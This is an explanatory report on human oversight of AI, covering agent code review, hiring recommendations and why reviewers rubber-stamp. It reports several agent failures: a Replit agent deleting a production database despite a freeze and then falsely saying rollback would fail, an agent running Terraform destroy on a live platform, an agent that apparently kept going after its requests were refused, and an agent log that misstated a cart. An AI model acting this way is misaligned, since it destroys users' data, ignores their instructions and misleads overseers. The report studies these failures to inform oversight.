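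Participants had to pass automatic checks before handing in their work. Code with the visible defect failed these checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Code with the silent defect passed them but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One task, for example, was to add up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should be zero.

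Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, so many had learned that a solution could pass the checks and still be wrong. One said this made the tasks seem to contain a trap. Developers at work rarely get such prompt feedback, so the first-round rate of 28% may be a better guide to everyday checking.

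In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Asking developers whether they were sure would therefore have identified few of the bad solutions. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

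Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of this gap must be time spent fixing the defect and testing the fix, so it doesn't show how many more defects people would catch if they had to spend five more minutes on each task.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants did more than run the required checks, so lack of effort was not the main problem. The table shows how far their checking got.

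| Stage reached | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did any extra checking | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

The biggest loss came between the first two stages. Many participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code, without deciding what might be wrong. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant. Participants checked no more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results more often.

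Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so another set of defects could have produced a very different average.

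A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time, though the evidence is weak. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The participants were checking short pieces of code that they had requested themselves. This is closer to a developer's own check before submitting a pull request than to code review by a colleague who didn't watch the agent write the code. A colleague might notice more, but might also know less about what the code was supposed to do. Real changes are also larger. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large or multi-file changes by agents difficult to review, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't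 fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### How people review agents' pull requests

GitHub's public records cover far more code than any experiment. They can show whether someone reviewed a pull request and whether the project merged it, but not what share of the agent's mistakes reviewers caught.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI tools, and 16% had visible human participation in the review. A missing record does not prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything.

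People reviewed human-written code in the same projects only slightly more often. Where the researchers could compare the two directly, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by human developers. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on developers' pull requests. The study did not separate the remaining comments, which ranged from detailed criticism to "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

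Other evidence suggests that code people write with AI gets less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests of this kind had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor who submitted them. Projects also closed these pull requests faster than those written by people alone or by AI alone.

Human review of agents' code may have increased quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked at the full history of projects that use agents. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. However, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

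Agents' code then gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. GitHub's rule that developers can't approve changes they asked Copilot to make is consistent with treating the developer as the author.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite research that followed individual reviewers and found the opposite trend, with more approvals and fewer comments over time. Both findings could be right if more people now review agents' code but each looks at it less closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that people reviewed the AI-generated code more closely, or that it needed more correction.

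Studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones, and that Claude Code's pull requests did worse than human pull requests from the same authors and projects. But a rejection often doesn't mean that a reviewer caught a mistake. Researchers who read rejected pull requests by hand found that the main reasons for rejection were that reviewers had abandoned them, that they duplicated other work, or that they failed automatic builds or tests.

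A merge is equally hard to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. Those revisions are better evidence of useful review than approval alone, because somebody changed the result. The paper also cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality.

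*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of a merge, for both human and agent work. A high merge rate may therefore partly reflect trust in the contributor rather than careful review of each change.

### Two deleted production databases

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database without having to pass a checkpoint. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur testing the tool, had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The software did not enforce this instruction by pausing for his answer. The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data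 manually. In response, Replit automatically separated development databases from production ones and began work on a planning-only mode.

In a second case, the developer could have stopped the agent but chose not to. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is Alexey Grigorev's account of moving a website to Amazon's cloud service with Claude Code in February 2026. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a "state file" for its record of what already exists, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer.

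Terraform can show a plan of its changes before making them. Grigorev let the agent generate the plan and make the changes without reviewing the plan himself. Without a state file, Terraform began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file, which also described the live platform for his online courses. The agent started using that file, and Grigorev did not notice.

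The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not wait for him to confirm. It deleted the entire live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

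The agent's explanation was plausible but did not reveal that the state file had changed. A plan for the destroy command would have listed the production database for deletion. Reviewing that plan could have shown him the mistake, but he had delegated the review to the agent, so he judged the command from a short description without seeing what it would delete.

Amazon found a hidden copy of the database and restored it about 24 hours later. Grigorev has since added deletion protection and separate backups. His agents no longer run Terraform commands. He reads each plan and carries out every destructive action himself.

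## How often do recruiters overrule a wrong or biased recommendation?

In experiments, people went against a biased hiring recommendation about 10% to 45% of the time. Those who overruled the AI the most rejected fair advice as readily as discriminatory advice, and they did no better than random choice.

A recommendation can be wrong about one applicant, for instance when software misreads a CV and ranks a strong candidate below a weak one. It can also be biased, systematically favouring one group among equally good candidates. Bias is harder to catch from a single case. A developer can see that one command will delete a database, but a shortlist of two White men may be reasonable, and a recruiter might notice a pattern only after seeing many such lists.

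### Screening résumés with a racially biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much biased recommendations change people's choices. The study analysed decisions by 528 people in the United States, who were recruited online and did not need hiring experience. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student or cultural associations signalled race. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, based on earlier ratings of the work histories by a separate group of 40 people.

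The researchers discarded the 15% of rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. In the remaining rounds, participants were effectively deciding which of four qualified candidates to leave out.

Each participant did one round without AI and then three with simulated recommendations. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group. Severely biased ones included only the two candidates from one group. For moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates, or reversed those rates. The 16 jobs were either well paid, such as construction manager, or poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

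The table shows the estimated probability that a participant picked more White than non-White candidates.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

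Under moderate bias, participants' choices matched the AI's recommendations almost exactly. For high-status jobs, for example, the AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time and participants 75%. Under severe bias, participants resisted slightly, but still chose against the group the AI favoured in only 9% to 15% of rounds.

Participants accepted the AI's recommendation nine times out of ten, but all four candidates were suitable, so using the AI to break a tie was defensible in any one round. The harm appears when an employer fills hundreds of jobs this way and the ties keep going against the same group.

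A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. For high-status jobs, those who called the recommendations poor quality were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates when the AI severely favoured non-White candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them largely resisted severe bias that matched a familiar stereotype by favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones. Their choices shifted by only 4% on average, compared with 49.3% when the bias was reversed.

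Lead author Kyra Wilson concluded in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The results support a narrower claim, because participants as a whole followed even the most extreme bias, and only a subgroup in an exploratory analysis resisted stereotypical bias. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in that analysis.

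Wilson and colleagues also examined whether taking an implicit-association test could help. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status, and some employers use it in unconscious-bias training. Half of the study's design put the test before the résumé task and half put it after. When the test came first, participants' preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13% higher. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% lower preference for them in low-status jobs.

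This is weak evidence for a remedy. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. The effect is also for all rounds combined, including those without AI, so the test may have made people choose less stereotypically in general. That would counteract an AI that favoured White candidates for management jobs but reinforce one with the opposite bias.

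### Professionals who knew that the AI might discriminate

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in human resources and half in banking. The JRC told them about the bias.

The "applicants" were members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could. The human resources professionals chose one person to hire from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers made similar choices about whom to lend to, and earned more if the borrower had paid back more.

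The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group chose without AI. Another received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third received grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI's grades for two applicants differed most, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair and generic AIs equally often, and rated them equally fair despite having read which kind they were using.

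Participants were free to overrule the AI, but its advice still influenced whom they chose. Without AI, a woman had an advantage of about four percentage points over an otherwise similar man. This advantage disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, choices shifted towards men and away from Italians. The report's summary says that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, while its detailed results describe the same shift mainly as the loss of an existing preference for them. The reversal was clearest among male participants.

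Overruling the AI did not lead to better hires either. The applicants whom human resources professionals chose without AI had solved 59.1 sums on average, compared with 59.9 for those chosen with either AI. If the professionals had always followed the advice, the average would have been 61.2 with the fair AI and 64.8 with the generic one. The average applicant had solved 61, and the professionals' results without AI were statistically indistinguishable from random choice. These figures may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not check its predictions on a separate set of people.

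A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, calls this behaviour algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would help. Participants' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices as much with AI as without it. They were therefore adding their own biases to the AI's, and the two would cancel out only by chance.

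The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's view and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Better AI and less effort

Many of the JRC's professionals ignored advice that would have helped them, but an earlier field experiment found the opposite problem among recruiters with a good AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of them algorithmic recommendations. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The applicants' test scores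 gave the task a right answer, which most hiring decisions lack.

Recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, according to Big Think. They performed worse than recruiters with a lower-quality AI, who stayed more alert and got better at working with it. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that more experienced recruiters benefited from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with the stronger one.

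Dell'Acqua had predicted this with a mathematical model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. A better AI can then lead to worse decisions. As an invented example, suppose an AI judges 84 of 100 applicants correctly, and a careful recruiter fixes half of its 16 mistakes without adding any, so that together they get 92 right. If the employer buys an AI that gets 90 right and the recruiter stops checking, the result falls to 90. With an AI that gets 95 right, however, decisions improve even if the recruiter contributes nothing. Reduced effort therefore makes decisions worse overall only if the lost corrections outweigh the improvement in the AI.

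For the same reason, the experiment is a weak argument for buying a worse tool. An employer who knows that recruiters will check a better AI less carefully could still use it and find another way to keep them checking, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

### Searching for candidates on a real platform

Kaya and Bogers studied what recruiters did in their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya is employed. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of the 58,765 jobs in the 27-month study.

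The researchers compared the rate at which women in the database were selected with the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. A ratio of 0.8 means that if recruiters contacted 10 of every 1,000 men, they contacted 8 of every 1,000 women.

| How candidates were selected | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---:|
| AI's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiter's choices from the AI's list | 0.791 |
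| Recruiter's own search, skipping the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter's own search after checking the list | 0.876 |
| All choices by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |

Recruiters working alone contacted women at a more equal rate than the AI would have, and recruiters who checked its list and then searched for themselves came closest to parity. Most of this advantage came from the later search. When recruiters only picked people from the AI's list, they reduced its imbalance but did slightly worse than recruiters who had ignored the list. Similarly, reviewers at many hiring checkpoints can only accept or reject the software's candidates and have no easy way to look for others.

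Fairness also increased at each stage of a recruiter's work. In searches without AI, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates whose summaries appeared on the screen, 0.693 for those whose full CVs the recruiter opened, and 0.813 for those the recruiter contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that more deliberation led to fairer choices, and that heavier workloads may explain why the ratios varied from month to month. But they did not measure or vary the time spent on each candidate, so the pattern is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

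The comparison between checked and skipped lists has a similar weakness. Recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on a job's industry or apparent difficulty, so part of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 could come from differences in the kinds of jobs in each group. It would take a randomised trial to show that looking at the AI's list made the later search fairer.

It is also unclear how recruiters reduced a gender imbalance when Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in the search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for a diverse list, consciously or not. Another possibility is that they never noticed the AI's bias, but judged the CVs differently because they couldn't see names and photos. The AI may have learned from choices recruiters made when those details were still visible.

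### Why people followed one AI and ignored another

Wilson's participants sided with a severely biased AI about 90% of the time, while the JRC's professionals followed even its strongest advice only 55% of the time. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good, so participants had little besides the AI's advice to base their choice on, whereas the JRC's applicants differed in age, education and other visible characteristics that the professionals already had opinions about. Wilson's participants also had a time limit. The JRC warned one group about discrimination, but this cannot be the main explanation because people with the fair AI ignored its advice just as often. No experiment has varied these conditions together, so nobody knows how much each one mattered.

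The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are useful or careless. The professionals in the JRC study rejected about 45% of the strongest recommendations, which a company might see as vigilance. But their choices produced worse results than following every recommendation would have, because they lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching any mistakes.

A recommendation can be both accurate and discriminatory. The JRC's generic AI picked applicants who solved more sums than those picked by the fair AI, and it did so partly by using gender and nationality. A professional who followed it would have hired better performers on average but treated women and Italians worse. Conversely, a recruiter who drew CVs from Jobindex's database by lottery would contact men and women at equal rates, but most of them would be unsuitable.

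Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure error and bias separately in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They create pairs of résumés in which one candidate has all of the other's relevant qualifications and more, so preferring the weaker candidate is an error. They also create pairs with identical qualifications but different signals of race and gender. A screener should treat these candidates as equal and, if it has to choose, pick each group about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs. Castleman and colleagues tested only AI models, but researchers could give human reviewers the same pairs together with a wrong recommendation.

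Wilson's experiment resembles the equal pairs, so it measures how bias spreads from the AI to people, not whether they would reject a weak candidate whom the AI had ranked first. Dell'Acqua's task had correct answers, so it measured accuracy. Jobindex has only indirect evidence of accuracy because it doesn't know whom employers eventually hired. It knows how candidates responded when contacted, and fairer lists did not receive fewer positive responses. That suggests no large trade-off between fairness and finding interested candidates, but interested candidates may still be wrong for the job.

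### What laboratory screening leaves out

All the laboratory participants saw every candidate, but the ICO found that in real hiring, low scorers may get little or no human attention. The experiments therefore don't capture wrong recommendations that go uncorrected because nobody reads the application, and this could matter more than poor judgement of the applications people do read.

The tasks were also short. Wilson's participants made four sets of choices in about 25 minutes, and the JRC's professionals compared 12 pairs. Someone with 1,000 applications has much more reason to rely on the AI and much more time to get tired or bored. But a working recruiter may also learn where a tool tends to go wrong. At Jobindex, the ratio for recruiters who checked the AI's list rose over the 27 months, which Kaya and Bogers think may reflect such learning. However, the AI's own top recommendations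 also became fairer without retraining, so the mix of people in the database may have changed too.

Laboratory participants knew little about the job beyond what the researchers told them. Adding numbers is easy to score, but no recruiter has years of experience predicting from age and income who will be good at it. In ordinary hiring, a recruiter might know that an employer trains its staff well, ask the hiring manager which skills are essential, or call a candidate about a gap in a CV. This information could help the recruiter correct the software, but it could also introduce prejudices that an experiment with simplified profiles would miss.

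Finally, the participants faced few consequences for their choices. Wilson and colleagues paid each participant a flat $8.65. The JRC's professionals could earn a little more by choosing well, but none of them would have to work with the person they hired or explain to a manager why they had rejected the candidate the AI recommended. Those pressures could make recruiters more careful or more compliant, and interviews with the JRC participants suggest that loyalty to the employer would often determine which.

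## Why does careful review turn into rubber-stamping?

Few reviewers intend to rubber-stamp. Long before coding agents existed, researchers in aviation, radiology and airport security had worked out how careful checking declines. Five causes matter most here: habituation to repeated requests, over-reliance on automation, the rarity of mistakes, competing work, and incentives that reward speed. They often act together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a particular careless approval.

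### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps happening without consequence. A developer reads the first permission prompt of the day because it is new. By the fortieth, they recognise the box and click before reading the command. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about an agent's requests: "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make AI agents, have named habituation as a core weakness of approving actions one at a time.

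The catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell over a session, which fits this explanation, but that comparison was between different people. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time. It covered 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The data included 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of people's reviews.

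More approvals would be sensible if the agents had improved, and Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no measure of code quality. However, better agents should have raised everyone's approvals at about the same time, and a reviewer's experience with agents predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, which the researchers take as a sign of habituation. Part of that link would exist without habituation, though, because a reviewer who requests changes has to write down what to change. Some loss of scrutiny seems likely, but its size is unknown.

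### Automation bias and complacency

People can become habituated to any repeated prompt, including a cookie banner, whereas automation bias arises only when the advice comes from a machine. Complacency is the related habit of monitoring a usually reliable system too little. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in.

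*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concluded that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one, and practice alone did not overcome it. Automation bias led people to miss problems the machine had not flagged and to act on its incorrect recommendations. Both affected experts as well as novices.

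In one experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

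Reviewers can trust an agent's account of its work in the same way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Later in the research, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, though an agent can do that and still get one step wrong.

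### Rare mistakes

Reviewers also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. In the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

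Rarity does not seem to make targets harder to recognise. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates two things. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. If H is the share of real targets that a person reports and F is the share of harmless cases they wrongly report, then:

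- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A hypothetical reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 stops 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of safe ones. If the criterion rises to 1, the same reviewer stops only 50% of dangerous commands and 2% of safe ones, even though their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed.

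*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

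When one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rarely objects makes fewer errors overall. Raising the criterion for objecting would therefore make sense if every error did equal harm, but a deleted database does far more harm than an unnecessary question.

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Developers get similar feedback every time they approve a command and nothing goes wrong.

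Boredom may explain much of the effect. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether their minds had wandered. They made more mistakes when they had, and most analyses could explain the missed targets without considering their rarity. The researchers still think that rarity has some direct effect, because the statistical margins were small and two decades of earlier work support it. The remedy depends on the cause. Bored reviewers need shorter sessions or more varied work, while reviewers with a high criterion for flagging a problem need a reason to expect danger.

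Few remedies for missing rare targets have worked in the laboratory. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

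Reading a command differs from spotting a letter because the developer has to work out what the command will do. The gap in catch rates between Yan's participants, who often encountered overreach, and Anthropic's testers is at least consistent with a low-prevalence effect, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

### Workload and divided attention

Developers often start an agent so that they can do something else while it works. Eight of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later. Many found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment something happened. Complacency appears in these conditions, where the person's own work competes with the review for attention.

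A growing queue may have a similar effect on code review. Among the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while they left fewer comments. Most likely, the code waited longer and reviewers did not spend more time examining it, but GitHub's records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

Giving reviewers more information can add to their workload. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. Yet 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. People may want a record to consult after something goes wrong, even if they can't read it all as it appears.

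### Incentives

A reviewer may also have good reasons to hurry. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that when something is due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything." The developer would generate the code, test that it worked and ship it. Everyone notices at once when a careful review causes a delay, but a careless review usually causes no harm, and any harm may surface weeks later in somebody else's work. In hiring, a slow review visibly keeps a vacancy open.

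Most of this evidence is self-reported. The visual search experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some support for changing the rewards. When some targets earned more than others, people found rare ones faster and more accurately than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence. Paying reviewers to find mistakes might therefore help without fully offsetting the rarity of mistakes.

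### The cost of catching one dangerous command

Skipping prompts can be a reasonable choice for the person who does it. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading each prompt takes ten seconds. On average, a developer has to read for 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, to meet one dangerous prompt. Catching it takes at least that long, because a reader may not recognise the danger. The average reading time per catch is

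t ÷ (p × c)

where t is the time per prompt, p is the share of prompts that are dangerous and c is the catch rate. If the developer recognises half of the dangerous commands, each catch takes 5.6 hours. This leaves out the time needed to get back to work after every interruption.

Now suppose that approving a dangerous command creates 40 hours of work for the company, only one of which falls on the developer who approved it. The developer would spend 5.6 hours reading prompts to save one hour, so clicking through is reasonable. The company wants the developer to read each prompt because the same 5.6 hours would save it 40. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day also sees a dangerous one only about every 20 working days, while a company with 200 such developers gets ten a day.

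The conflict is sharper in hiring. If one in 100 low-scored applications has the wrong score and each takes three minutes to read, a recruiter needs at least five hours on average to find an error. By then the recruiter may already have enough good candidates. The applicant bears most of the loss from a wrong score, so the employer, unlike the software company, may have little financial reason to pay for the reading.

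Showing the developer fewer, riskier prompts can stop more dangerous commands in less time. Suppose a filter passes only 50 of every 1,000 prompts to the developer but lets one dangerous command in ten run without asking. At 30 seconds each, the 50 prompts take 25 minutes. If the developer now recognises 80% of the dangerous commands, because they are less rare and there is more time for each, the filter and the developer together stop 72%. A developer who reads everything stops 50% and takes more than six times as long. The gain depends on a good filter, because if it let half of the dangerous commands through, the two together would stop only 40%.

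Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 agent actions. An AI model scored each action's risk, and actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judged perfectly up to a set number of prompts, after which its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further prompt, to a minimum of 20%.

| Prompts before fatigue begins | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
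|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending every action to the reviewer was never the safest choice. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, not from observations of people. Two-thirds of the simulated actions also counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulation shows how extra prompts could make a system less safe, but not how many prompts a company's developers can handle.

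### Three failures that look alike in a log

A log may record three different failures as "approved". The reviewer may not have looked, may have looked but been unable to tell that something was wrong, or may have seen the problem but had no practical power to refuse.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, for example because users had switched off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not contain enough information for a decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run, and the user can't tell what that code does by reading the prompt more carefully.

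Most participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did check the output. But in 23 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, their extra checks were too general to find it, and in five more they investigated a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. One participant understood what the code was supposed to produce but not all of how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests.

A reviewer's lack of power is harder to see from outside. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but carried on, and the developer suspected it had found a way around the refusals. The developer could refuse particular actions but had no clear way to rule out the whole approach. In hiring, the obstacle is more likely to be a manager or a policy. The professionals in the JRC study, for instance, were reluctant to challenge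 their employers' guidelines.

| Failure | Main remedies | What training or warnings can do |
|---|---|---|
| Did not look | Fewer and riskier prompts, varied work, no targets that reward volume | Restore attention for a while |
| Looked but could not tell | Evidence of what the action will do, a way to test it, a reviewer who knows the subject | Build knowledge of the subject, but not supply missing evidence |
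| Could tell but could not refuse | Time to delay the work, protection from penalties, refusals that the software enforces | Explain the reviewer's rights, but not create them |

Training people about AI has clear limits. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases after completing a 20-hour AI literacy course. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians randomly assigned flawed suggestions scored significantly lower than those given correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced this effect, but it did not eliminate it. The 2010 review, like Green, concluded that training does not prevent automation bias.

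Knowledge of the subject is more promising. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices, and advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners did. Warnings probably help less, since even a visible failure seemed to make people more alert only briefly.

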